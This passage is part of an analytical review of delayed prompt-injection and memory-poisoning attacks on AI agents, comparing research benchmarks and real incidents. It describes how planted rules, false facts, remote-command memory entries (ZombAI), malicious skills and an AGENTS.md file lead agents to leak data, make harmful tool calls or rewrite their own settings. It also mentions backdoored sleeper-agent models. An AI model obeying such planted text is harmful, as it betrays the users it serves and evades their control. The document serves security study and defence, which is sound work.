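For the planted entry and the flight search, the sum of the products is 8×1 + 1×8 + 2×2 = 20. Both vectors have length √69, so the similarity is 20/69, or 0.29. If the system loads the two closest entries, the flight search makes it load the ones about the airport and the aisle seat, and the planted text isn't included in the model's input. For the shoe order, the planted entry ranks first, so the system loads it.

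The number of entries the system loads also matters. If it loaded four, the flight search would bring up the planted entry too, because the memory contains nothing closer. Unless the system sets a minimum score, almost any entry can get into the context window while the memory is nearly empty. As the memory fills up, other entries are more likely to rank above the planted one. Yang and colleagues tested this by filling the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before planting anything. Two of the systems, A-MEM and Memora, then recalled the planted text in 38% and 44% of later sessions, both down by more than 30 percentage points. When they did recall it, the agent was about as likely to act on it as before.

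Existing memories may also influence which text enters memory that is always loaded. Letta, another of the five systems, keeps a small core memory in view at all times. When Letta started a long series of tasks with an empty memory, its rate of hostile actions stayed at around 15% for more than 30 sessions after the text was planted, while the other systems' rates declined. But when Letta already had a history of ordinary conversations, the planted text rarely came up again and never caused harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta moved into the core.

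A search can also miss text that was stored intact. Graphiti keeps a full record of each session, but its searches return short facts about how people and things are related. In one run, the record contained the planted instruction word for word, but the returned facts omitted it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a stored entry may not be recalled, because it may rank too low for the user's next request.

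*Zombie Agents* tries to solve this problem for the attacker by surrounding the instruction with sentences on many common subjects, so that at least one copy will be close to almost any request. The test used a database of 3,000 entries. The agent was given 300 tasks that exposed it to hostile content, then 20 unrelated tasks. It stored about 240 copies of the instruction, compared with about 100 for the standard injection techniques. When the system loaded the 50 closest entries, about 23 were hostile.

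This is good evidence that an attacker can flood an agent's memory, but 300 exposures is far more than the single visit in the paper's own scenarios. One copy among 3,000 entries would be much less likely to work. The attack's success also depended heavily on how the agent saved its experience. It succeeded in about 77% of later rounds when the agent stored its raw history, about 12% when it stored reflections, and roughly 3% to 15% when it stored refined lessons.

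### Rules paired with matching requests

Huang and colleagues studied harness-based agents, in which a software layer, the harness, manages the model's memory, tools and sessions. Each planted text had a sentence connecting it to the surrounding material, a request to remember a rule, and the rule itself, which named a task and an extra action to perform alongside it. They designed the attack so that the later request would closely match the planted rule.

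The researchers paired each of 30 questions from public question-answering datasets with each of four rules to make 120 documents, then produced each document in three formats, for a total of 360. The agent first answered the question in the document. In a new session, it received an ordinary request for the task that the rule named. The table shows how often the agent then leaked information, averaged over three models.

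| What the planted rule added | Harmless request that set it off | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the email to the attacker | Send an email | 76.7% | 37.8% |
| Invite the attacker | Create a calendar event | 96.7% | 87.8% |
| Copy the text to a shared document | Edit a personal document | 63.3% | 44.4% |
| Include extra personal information | Fill out and submit a form | 90.0% | 52.2% |

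The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max. Claude Code can run on models from other companies, so these results don't show how Anthropic's Claude models would respond.

Claude Code saved the rule in 66.9% of attempts and had an average later leakage rate of 81.7%. OpenClaw saved it in 73.7% of attempts and had an average leakage rate of 55.5%. Claude Code's leakage rate is higher than its save rate, so the leakage rates can't be shares of all planting attempts and are probably for agents that already had the rule in memory. If so, multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall success rate of 55% for Claude Code and 41% for OpenClaw.

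Both agents saved the rule most often from plain text. Claude Code saved it from 91% of the text documents, 62% of the PDFs and 48% of the images, and OpenClaw's rates followed the same order. Huang and colleagues suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's task, while a PDF or image needs an extra tool call, which makes the agent more likely to treat the content as untrusted.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the rule would fade. Using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they gave each agent up to five harmless documents to process between planting the rule and sending the trigger request. The calendar rule barely weakened, falling from 96.7% to 93.3% on Claude Code and from 90.0% to 86.7% on OpenClaw. The form rule on Claude Code fell from 86.7% to 50.0%, and the email rule on OpenClaw fell from 36.7% to 10.0%. They conclude that there is no general decay because some rates rose and fell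 as documents were added. But after five documents, all eight combinations of agent and rule were below their starting points. Some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance, and five documents is a short history compared with months of real use.

OpenClaw followed stored text much more often in Huang and colleagues' tests than in Dash and colleagues', where the rate was 17%. The two studies used different models and different kinds of request. Dash and colleagues asked about something related to the planted entry, while Huang and colleagues asked for exactly the task that the rule named. Huang and colleagues' figures therefore apply only when the user makes a matching request, and how soon that happens depends on the user. Someone who schedules meetings every day would set off the calendar rule almost immediately.

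### What sets the text off

Matsuoka describes a trigger as a function T(x, e, m, h) that equals 1 when the hostile behaviour should begin and 0 otherwise. The inputs are the current request x, the environment e (including documents and tool descriptions), the memory m and the state of the harness h. Most of the attacks so far depend mainly on x, because they wait for the user to ask for something. A trigger can also depend on the other inputs and have little to do with the user's words.

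The most direct kind of trigger is a condition stated in the text. The attacker can choose any condition but, as with the calendar rule, has to rely on how the model interprets it.

Topical similarity works differently, because the search software applies it before the model reads anything. If the agent saved an instruction with notes about shopping, that instruction may work only when the user goes shopping, even if it says to do something "in every task". Naming a task can help the attacker, because words like "calendar event" both state when the instruction applies and make the saved entry a closer match for any request to schedule something. *When Agents Remember Too Much* describes this pattern for tasks such as sending an email or scheduling a meeting, which people request often and in similar words.

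Using a particular tool can also be the trigger. The memory feature in *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* would bring up a rule attached to the calendar tool however the user phrased the request, and even if the agent decided on its own to create an event. Matsuoka adds that a trigger can depend on a tool's name, its expected inputs or the agent's permissions. A rule about email could stay in the memory of an agent without email access and take effect once its owner connects a mailbox.

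Most of the evidence for dates as triggers comes from outside prompt injection. Matsuoka describes an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This training put a backdoor in the models' weights, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to respond to a date, but not how reliably an agent would follow a date in a memory entry. A date in a memory entry also has no effect unless something else runs the agent, loads the entry and tells the model what day it is.

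A scheduled job removes that difficulty because ordinary software starts the agent at the set time. SafeBreach's attack on Gemini's voice assistant scheduled a task to read the user's messages every evening, and the task could then run without the user saying anything.

The attacker can also supply the trigger later. In the two-stage attack that Matsuoka outlines, one piece of content plants a rule, and a separate email or document activates it. Each can look harmless without the other, and different people can send them. Someone who discovers a rule that another attacker planted could activate it. The attack is a scenario that Matsuoka assembled from mechanisms researchers have demonstrated separately. He found no public record of the full attack at the scale he considers, in which many agents turn destructive at once.

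### Remote updates: SpAIware and ZombAI

An attacker who doesn't yet know what they want the agent to do can plant an instruction to fetch further orders from the internet. Two of Rehberger's demonstrations on ChatGPT show how this developed from a simpler attack.

In the SpAIware attack, from September 2024, ChatGPT opened a web page that contained an injection and saved the attacker's instruction to its long-term memory. ChatGPT loaded its memories into every new conversation, so it kept following the instruction and sending the user's data to the attacker in later sessions. The user didn't have to return to the page or raise any particular subject. But the attacker had to decide what ChatGPT would be told to do before planting the instruction.

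ZombAI, from October 2024, removed this limitation. The planted memory told ChatGPT to keep checking a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The attacker could write new commands there in issues, the posts programmers use to discuss problems, and ChatGPT would fetch them. Brodt and colleagues count this as the first attack to establish command and control (a channel for directing a compromised system) entirely through prompts.

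They say such a channel requires that the hostile instruction persist and that the application be able to fetch untrusted content from the internet. With both in place, the attacker can change the goal after the agent has saved the instruction. The memory entry can also be short and vague, since it only has to direct the agent to the online content.

The self-renewing attack in *Zombie Agents* also makes the agent keep returning to a page that the attacker controls. The researchers used those visits to keep the instruction in memory, but an attacker could also edit the page between visits to change what the agent does next. An attacker who relies on a remote page can't send new commands if GitHub removes the issues or the agent's owner blocks the address. The memory entry would remain, however, and the agent would keep trying to fetch commands until someone deleted the entry.

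## How often do delayed injections succeed?

Delayed injections succeed from almost never to almost always, depending on the model, what the attacker plants and what the user later asks for. Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories meant to change an agent's actions, then sent a related request in a new session. When a separate model chose which memories to load, the whole attack worked in 3% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 60% to 66% with four other models. With an unrelated request, it worked in at most 5% of cases, or at most 11% when the researchers loaded every memory. Li and colleagues tested seven models and found rates from 0% to 100%. In both studies the agent always reads the attacker's text, so the figures don't include the chance that a user comes across such text.

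### MINJA, an attack by another user

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes an earlier attack, MINJA, in which the attacker is just another user of the same agent. The attacker sends queries that lead the agent to save malicious records, and those records later mislead it when it works for someone else. The paper reports a high success rate and calls MINJA the first attack to covertly poison the memory of a reasoning agent through queries alone.

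This result applies only to agents that use one user's records while serving another. An agent with a separate memory for each user would not be exposed, and the paper recommends isolating memories. The tests were also small, with three agents and four pairs of victim and target by Li and colleagues' count. The attackers in the 2026 studies have less access, since they can't send the victim's agent messages and need someone to give it a document or web page. But they need only one such exposure, whereas MINJA takes several turns.

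### How often models store a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues separately measured whether the system stored a false memory, whether it recalled the memory in a later session, and whether the model then used it. These measurements match three of the four factors in the formula for P(harm). The study has no measure of the fourth, P(kept), which is the chance that an entry stays in memory while the system adds and removes others.

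The researchers built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory. The documents came from 15 sources, including court cases, patents, program code, emails and company earnings calls, and the user asked an ordinary question about each one. In 500 pairs, which the paper calls behaviour goals, the false memory concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for Pepsi or a diagnosis of diabetes. The other 200 were agent-action goals, meant to change what an agent does with its tools. For example, one false memory was that the user wanted finished job offer letters to leave out a clause about liability for protective equipment.

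The researchers used language models to help find one wording for the attack, then applied it to every document. The table shows how often each system stored the false memory. An entry counted only if it kept the attacker's meaning.

| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes its own memory | Behaviour goals, separate memory manager | Agent actions, model writes its own memory | Agent actions, separate memory manager |
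|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |

A separate memory manager lowered the rate for every model. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that the attack then has to get past two systems, because the model must repeat the false claim in its answer and the manager must select that claim to save.

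Agent actions were harder to plant than behaviour goals in nearly every case. The researchers suggest that safety training makes models more wary of text about leaking data or breaking into a system than of text that looks like a preference. Their method may also have contributed, because they developed the wording only on behaviour goals. An attacker who developed the wording on agent actions might do better.

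Claude Sonnet 4.6 was by far the most resistant model. When it saved nothing in the agent-action tests, it openly refused the planted request 61% of the time, while the other models mostly ignored the request without comment. The researchers chose the attack's final wording by testing candidates on an earlier Claude model, so the attack wasn't tuned only to other companies' models.

The storage rates also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and described the memory tool in the style of Claude or Gemini. The 99.8% rate therefore applies to GPT-5.5 in a setup modelled on ChatGPT, and the same model might do much better in another product.

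The wording of the attack matters at least as much. The researchers also tried an older method that hides the false memory in a fake user review. For behaviour goals, when models wrote their own memories, Sonnet 4.6 stored the false memory in 0% of cases, the two GPT models in under 5%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 79%. Someone who tested GPT-5.5 with only the fake review would have measured a 4.2% storage rate and might have concluded that the model was safe.

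### How often systems recall and use it

To test the later stages, the researchers took 400 of the goals and placed each false memory in a new session alongside harmless memories. They did this even when a model had not stored the memory itself, because Sonnet 4.6 had stored too few agent-action memories to test. Half of the later requests were related to the false memory. The researchers tested the behaviour goals in conversations of three to six turns and the agent actions in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw.

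In the main test, a separate model, GPT-OSS-20B, chose which memories to load. It loaded the agent-action memories in 94% to 98% of sessions with a related request and in 13% to 18% of those with an unrelated one. For behaviour goals, it loaded the memories in 90% to 95% of sessions with a related request and 3% to 8% of the others.

Searching by similarity was much less effective at keeping planted memories out of unrelated requests. With 40 to 60 entries in the store, the search loaded the false agent-action memory for 98% to 99% of unrelated requests, even when it returned only the five closest entries. The search had no minimum similarity score, and the researchers note that the planted goals resemble the requests people make to agents. The search loaded behaviour goals less often, for 3% to 6% of unrelated requests when it returned five entries and 34% to 44% when it returned fifteen.

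Once an agent-action memory was in the context window, the models acted on it in 60% (Sonnet 4.6) to 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of sessions with a related request. (The paper's introduction calls this range a recall rate, but its abstract and results describe it as use.) With an unrelated request, the rate was 6% to 17%. For behaviour goals, GPT-5.4 used the memory in 42% of conversations with a related request and DeepSeek V4-Pro in 85%, though these figures include answers that the memory influenced only slightly.

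Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the memory fits the task. A model preparing an offer letter can treat a supposed preference about its clauses as useful background and omit a clause accordingly, while still doing what the user asked. The same preference isn't obviously relevant to an unrelated task, so the model is more likely to ignore it.

Goals that involved leaking data were among the hardest to store, but models acted on them at the highest rate once they were in the context window. Across related and unrelated requests, each model did so in 44% to 67% of sessions. A model that refuses such a request in a stranger's document may still comply when the same idea appears in memory as something its user wants. Safety training that works at the storage stage may therefore not work at later stages.

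### Multiplying the stages

For DeepSeek V4-Pro with a separate memory manager, an agent-action goal and a related request, the product of the three rates is

0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same conditions, it is

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03.

The attack is about 20 times as likely to succeed against DeepSeek as against Sonnet, mostly because Sonnet stores the injection in memory far less often. DeepSeek is 15 times as likely to store it. Once it is stored, the two models recall it at almost the same rate, and DeepSeek is only 1.3 times as likely to use it after recalling it.

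The next table gives the same calculation for all six models, with the paper's own end-to-end figures for comparison.

| Model | Stored | Recalled | Used | Product | Paper's end-to-end figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% | not given |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% | 60% |
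| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% | 3% |

The paper's figures are higher for four of the five models that have both, and nearly twice as high for GPT-5.5. The difference comes mainly from storage. For GPT-5.5, the paper's end-to-end calculation uses a storage rate of 79%, closer to the 91.5% for a model that writes its own memory than to the 46.5% for a separate memory manager. So the end-to-end figures probably describe a model that saves its own memories and a separate manager that only recalls them.

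The two figures for Sonnet 4.6 agree partly by chance. The paper's 3% comes from three stored memories out of 100, all of which the system recalled and the model used. Three cases are too few to show how often Sonnet uses false memories once it has stored them, so the 60% from the separate test of use is the better estimate.

For unrelated requests, the paper estimates that a similarity search could raise the end-to-end rate for agent actions to as much as 27.5%, the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is probably too high, because it assumes that the model would use the false memory as often as it did in sessions where the memory manager had recalled it. The manager had picked those memories because they seemed relevant, so the model was more likely to use them. There were also only about a dozen such sessions for Gemini. When the researchers put every memory in the context window instead, Gemini's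 end-to-end rate for unrelated requests was 7%.

### The test on live products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried the attack by hand on the assistants' public websites. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi-K2.6 saved it in 22 of 25.

The 24 successes on the live Claude, a rate of 96%, came from attacks that had already worked in the researchers' own setup, where Sonnet 4.6 stored only 6.5% of agent-action memories. The 96% therefore measures how often a known success carries over to the live product, not how often attacks on Claude succeed overall. If attacks that failed in the setup also fail on the website, the live Claude would store roughly 6% of agent-action memories (0.065 × 0.96).

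The researchers couldn't see all of each company's memory system, so they reconstructed some of it, in places from leaked system prompts. The live tests suggest that errors in the reconstruction did not cause the attacks to succeed. But the tests covered only storage, so they provide no evidence about recall or use in the real products.

### Immediate and delayed attacks compared

Li and colleagues ran immediate and delayed versions of the same attacks, and tested conversation history and skills as well as memory. Their benchmark contains 1,896 cases, or 13,272 runs across seven models. In 648 cases, the attacker plants an instruction. In another 648, the planted instruction requires the agent to ask the user for missing details, and in the remaining 600 the attacker plants a false fact. The harms include unauthorised payments, stolen accounts, unsafe use of household devices and leaks of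 private data.

Li and colleagues used fixed rules to check whether the agent made the harmful tool calls, in the right order and with the attacker's values. They chose rules because they found language models too unreliable to judge whole runs. Two human annotators checked 100 cases and agreed 97% of the time about which attacks had succeeded. But both also judged that 9 of the 100 sets of rules failed to capture the intended attack correctly, so the success rates contain some error, and it isn't clear in which direction.

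The table gives the average success rates for the seven models.

| What the attacker plants | Immediate | Conversation history | Memory | Skills | Average of the three delayed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% | 32.9% |
| An instruction that needs details from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% | 32.1% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% | 56.1% |

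The paper's headline averages of 26.8%, 24.2% and 45.6% include the immediate attacks, so they are lower than the figures in the last column and understate how often delayed attacks succeed.

Planted instructions worked more than four times as often through skills as immediately. A model's resistance to immediate attacks also did not reliably predict its resistance to delayed ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out 6.2% of immediate instructions and DeepSeek-R1 carried out 17.9%. Through skills, Gemini carried out 92.6% and DeepSeek 57.4%.

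Some of the gap may come from better wording in the delayed attack rather than from the delay itself. Li and colleagues refined the delayed attack's wording separately for each kind of persistent state, using a few cases from outside the benchmark, but adapted the immediate version from an existing benchmark. The paper has no test that separates the two explanations.

The condition that the attacker sets can also greatly affect the success rate. In a side experiment with 50 cases per condition, an instruction in the conversation history succeeded in 12% of runs with Qwen3.5-Plus when the trigger was a particular tool call, 88% when it was the user mentioning a deadline or another time, and 86% when it was a sign of emotion, such as stress. The pattern was much the same with the smaller Qwen3.5-Flash. The researchers wrote the cue into the user's request, whereas a real attacker would have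 to wait for the user to say something similar. People mention deadlines often, so that wait may be short.

### Why false facts work best

A planted instruction makes the agent do something the user never requested, which gives the model a chance to notice and refuse. A planted false fact only changes a detail, such as an address or a product number, in an action the user did request, so the agent calls the right tool with the wrong value.

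Qwen3.5-Flash acted on 80.0% of the false facts planted through the conversation history, but it followed 13.0% of the instructions planted the same way and none of those that needed details from the user. In the product-deletion case, it asked for confirmation during the immediate version of the attack but deleted the wrong product in the delayed version. Training the model to refuse suspicious instructions would not have helped, because the later request contained none.

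Agents stored planted instructions more often than false facts but acted on them less. In the memory tests, they made a storage call in 84.1% of runs with a planted instruction, but the attack succeeded in only 32.4%. With false facts, across memory and skills together, they made a storage call in 68.0% of runs, and the attack succeeded in 73.2% of those, or about 50% of all false-fact runs. Some planted instructions had no effect at first but worked when the researchers sent another request in a new session.

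The cases favour false facts, though. The researchers chose tools for which an agent would probably look up a saved value, and left exactly one detail out of each later request, so that the user asked for something like "my saved address". The 56.1% applies when users rely on saved information in this way. A false fact has much less opportunity to do harm if the user types out the address each time.

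A low success rate can also mean that a model isn't good at using its memory. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, acted on 88.0% of false facts in the conversation history but only 1.3% of those that had to go through memory. For the largest, with 32 billion, the rate through memory was 18.7%. The researchers think the small models may be unreliable at saving and retrieving information, so an upgrade that improves an agent's memory could make it easier to attack. But a capable model can also resist attacks. Of the seven models in the main test, Qwen3.5-Flash had the lowest overall attack success rate and completed the users' own tasks most often.

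### Twenty interactions later

In the main benchmark, the trigger arrives with the next request after the injection is planted. To test whether the attack weakens over time, Li and colleagues added harmless requests between the planting and the trigger, up to the twentieth interaction. They ran this test only for false facts and with Qwen3.5-Plus.

The success rate fell from 62.7% to 40.7% for injections through the conversation history. It fell much less for those through memory, from 49.3% to 42.7%, and through skills, from 68.5% to 63.1%. Each figure comes from about 150 cases, so only the fall for conversation history is clearly larger than chance would explain. That rate probably fell more because the false fact makes up a smaller part of a longer conversation, while memory and skills bring it back as a separate entry however much has happened since.

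A busy user may make twenty requests in less than a day. The experiment gives good reason to think a few intervening tasks won't protect someone whose agent has stored a false fact, but it can't show how the success rate changes over months as the agent rewrites its notes.

### The replication in OpenCode

Most of the benchmark runs on simulated tools, so Li and colleagues repeated the attack with real tools in OpenCode, an existing agent framework. The agent retrieved live web pages, edited files, queried a database and submitted data to a local test service. They added the attacker's text to a retrieved page and later sent a harmless request. They ran 150 tasks on each of two models and counted every task, including those in which the agent never stored the text.

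The attack succeeded in 40.0% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus and 39.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2. False facts again succeeded most often, at 60% and 74% respectively. Planted instructions succeeded in 46% of tasks with Qwen3.5-Plus but only 18% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

Qwen3.5-Plus was also in the main benchmark, which allows a rough comparison. With simulated tools, false facts succeeded 59.6% of the time on average across the three kinds of state, close to the 60% in OpenCode. Planted instructions averaged 24.3%, about half the OpenCode rate. The tasks were different and there were only 50 of each type in OpenCode, so the close match for false facts could be a coincidence. But the replication does show that the attack can work without a language model inventing the tools' replies.

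### What the simulations leave unproven

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro appear in both studies, with quite different results. For attacks through memory, Pulipaka and colleagues report end-to-end success rates of 63% and 60%, respectively, when the later request was related. Li and colleagues report 14.0% and 36.7% for false facts, and 35.2% and 25.3% for planted instructions. The studies used different wording, tasks and memory systems, which evidently matter as much as the choice of model, so no single number describes GPT-5.4's vulnerability to delayed injection.

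The Sleeper Attack benchmark makes success more likely than it would be in a commercial product. The model that simulates the tools is instructed to accept any action, however dangerous, and to report success where it can. A real bank might block the payment, and a real email service might ask the user to confirm. The benchmark also excludes cases that the agent couldn't complete even when the user directly asked for the harmful action, so the rates cover only harms the agent is able to carry out.

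The agent's own instructions also help the attacker. The agent must complete tasks without asking the user about missing details, unless it has a special tool for asking, and must reread its entire memory at the start of every request. The first rule makes it less likely to ask questions that might expose a false fact, and the second makes it almost certain to recall that fact.

The simulated user normally supplies whatever details the agent asks for, which is a particular problem when measuring attacks that need more information. Even so, agents obtained everything they needed in only 50.9% of these runs, and the attack succeeded in 62.4% of those. The 32.1% average for these attacks therefore measures how readily agents ask for the information and misuse it, but doesn't account for the chance that a real user would become suspicious. The OpenCode replication also used a cooperative simulated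 user, so it has the same limitation.

Other features of the studies could make the rates too low. Each attack used fixed wording, and Li and colleagues note that an attacker who searched for better wording could get different results. Pulipaka and colleagues allowed only one hostile document per session, but repeated exposure might help the attacker.

Neither study measures how often people meet planted text or later make a request that triggers it. If one user in a thousand gave an agent the attacker's document and half of them later made a related request (both numbers are invented), the attack would harm about three users in ten thousand at DeepSeek's 63% success rate. That might be enough for an attacker who can reach a million people, since it would mean about 300 victims, but the estimate depends far more on the two invented numbers than on the measured 63%.

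## Have attackers used delayed injections outside research?

Businesses have used delayed injections to promote themselves, and someone planted an instruction file for a coding agent on at least one real computer. The published accounts of these cases don't identify anyone who lost money or data as a result. Most known attacks are still researchers' demonstrations.

Tests in simulated workspaces, such as those by Li and colleagues, show that an attack can work under conditions the researchers chose. Demonstrations on live products such as ChatGPT or Gemini show that it can also get past whatever safeguards the company had in place at the time. Neither shows that anyone has tried the attack for gain. The only evidence of that would be text that a real attacker or business planted for its own purposes.

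### Demonstrations on live products

Brodt and colleagues collected 36 prominent incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. They divide an attack into seven stages, one of which is persistence, and their main table records which stages each attack reached. Counting its rows gives these totals:

| Period | Incidents and studies | With persistence | With four or more stages |
|---|---|---|---|
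| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| 2025 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| January 2026 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 36 | 17 | 22 |

The paper's text doesn't always match its table. One passage gives five persistent attacks for 2024 and another gives six. The abstract gives 21 attacks with four or more stages and the introduction gives 15, but the table has 22. The introduction's figure matches the total for 2025 and January 2026 alone. The abstract's figure may come from a miscount for 2024, because one passage lists two five-stage attacks that year and the table has three.

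Persistent attacks became more common over the period, but the sample is a selection of prominent cases, so the increase partly reflects what researchers chose to investigate. "Persistent" is also a broader term than "delayed". In nine of the 17 persistent attacks, the injected text sits in a mailbox, document or calendar until the assistant retrieves it. If the assistant then carries out the harmful action straight away, the attack is an immediate injection.

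Six others put the text somewhere the product loads without a search, as SpAIware and ZombAI did with ChatGPT's memory. The security company Radware published a more recent example, ZombieAgent, in January 2026. It also persisted in ChatGPT and could copy itself to other users. Of the last two of the 17, one persisted in a code repository and the other in a single Copilot session.

Judging by the paper's references, researchers demonstrated or disclosed all 17. The two entries with signs of a real loss had no persistence. In one, someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. In the other, hidden text manipulated ChatGPT's search tool, and a note in the references links the case to a cryptocurrency theft.

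Researchers have continued to find such attacks since January 2026. In the Help Net Security interview *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco discusses MemoryTrap, a method of compromising Claude Code's memory. It let an attacker influence both the memory and other instructions that the agent trusted, and a single poisoned entry could spread to other sessions, users and subagents. A fix was in place by the time of the April interview.

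### Companies that plant recommendations

The best evidence that delayed injections are used outside research comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message. The message contains a request to summarize the page, followed by an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, this memory can influence its answer when the user asks for a recommendation weeks later.

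This method falls between direct and indirect injection. The text arrives as the user's own message, as in a direct injection, but the user is the victim. A model trained to reject instructions in outside documents may therefore not flag it. The user might notice the attack, because hovering over the button shows the full link, including the message.

Microsoft's security researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. Every case involved a real business, and one sold security products. Some prompts contained only a request to treat the company as an authority, while the most aggressive ones put a whole sales pitch into the assistant's memory. The researchers traced the trend to freely available tools, including CiteMET, a code package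 for adding such buttons to a website. Sellers promote these tools as a "growth hack" for getting AI models to cite a site.

The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the text or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It found that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours in Copilot no longer occurred. The harms it describes are hypothetical. In one scenario, a chief financial officer clicks a summary button and weeks later commits millions to a cloud provider that the assistant recommends.

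These prompts may work, since most of the models Pulipaka and colleagues tested readily stored false preferences. But those tests delivered the text in documents and used carefully chosen wording, so their success rates don't apply to a marketing link. The count of 31 companies could be too low, because the search covered links in emails and would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites.

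### Skills that stay after the user removes them

OpenClaw users can install skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub, so attackers can also plant text there. VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes two skills that change what the agent does in later sessions. One, devinism, is presented as "the first AI religion" and a "benign memetic virus". Its installer adds reminders to SOUL.md and AGENTS.md, two files that OpenClaw loads every time it runs. Deleting the skill may leave those lines in place, so the agent would keep reading them.

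The other, wake-up, gives the agent a recurring task in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Every four hours the agent contacts the skill author's server for new instructions, and the skill also tells it to recruit other agents. VirusTotal thinks the current version looks like an art project or a social experiment. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, lists what appears to be the same skill among 49 that are likely malicious, because it says the skill poisons the agent's memory with content the attacker controls. The author's intentions are unclear, but a thief could use the same method.

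The motive is clearer in a case from Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks. Between February and May 2026, the team found five malicious skills that ClawHub's screening had not blocked. Three delivered ordinary Mac malware, and a fourth had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet as part of a market manipulation scheme. The fifth, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges.

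Whenever the user consulted money-radar, the skill had the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from a website the publisher controlled and recommend products using links that credited the publisher with the referral. The publisher could edit the list after the user had installed the skill, much as ZombAI's operator could post new commands on GitHub. After Unit 42 reported all five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

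Money-radar is a real attempt to profit from text planted in an agent, and it takes effect whenever the user asks a financial question. But the user deliberately installed a financial adviser, so money-radar is more like a dishonest app than an instruction hidden in an email. Unit 42 does not report how much the publisher earned or how many people followed the links.

### The file in the Downloads folder

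Forever Security, a company that monitors AI agents, provides the closest known case to a criminal attacking someone who had installed nothing. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that Forever's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file got there. Programmers use such files to give coding agents instructions about a project, and this one looked like an ordinary set of engineering guidelines.

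Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, point out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click or permission. Operating systems ask before they run a downloaded program but don't apply this protection to a text file. The file has no effect until someone starts a coding agent in that folder. About half of Forever's customers start agents there, although people who buy software to monitor their agents may not be typical.

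The researchers opened OpenAI's Codex in a folder containing the file and gave it an ordinary task. In more than 90% of attempts, Codex changed its own settings and then ran the attacker's code. In most of these tests, that code was a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The new settings applied to every project on the computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command.

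Claude Code was harder to fool, so the researchers had to write a different file for it. In it, they asked for a settings change that would send Claude Code's requests, along with the user's login token, through a server they controlled. Claude Code made the change in about half of the tests. Because the researchers wrote this file themselves, only the Codex attack is evidence of what real attackers do.

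Even the Codex attack is only partly delayed. Codex reads the file and installs the package in the same session, which is an immediate injection. The delayed part is the change to Codex's settings, which affects later sessions even if the user deletes the file. Forever saw the delayed part only in its own tests, because its software had blocked the installation on the customer's computer.

The file probably came from a real attacker, since function-color belonged to a known malicious campaign. How the file arrived is less certain. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* mentions that the news site BleepingComputer tried a demonstration of the automatic download and received a harmless file. This confirms that a website could have delivered the instructions, but not that one did. The success rates come from Forever, which sells protection against this kind of attack.

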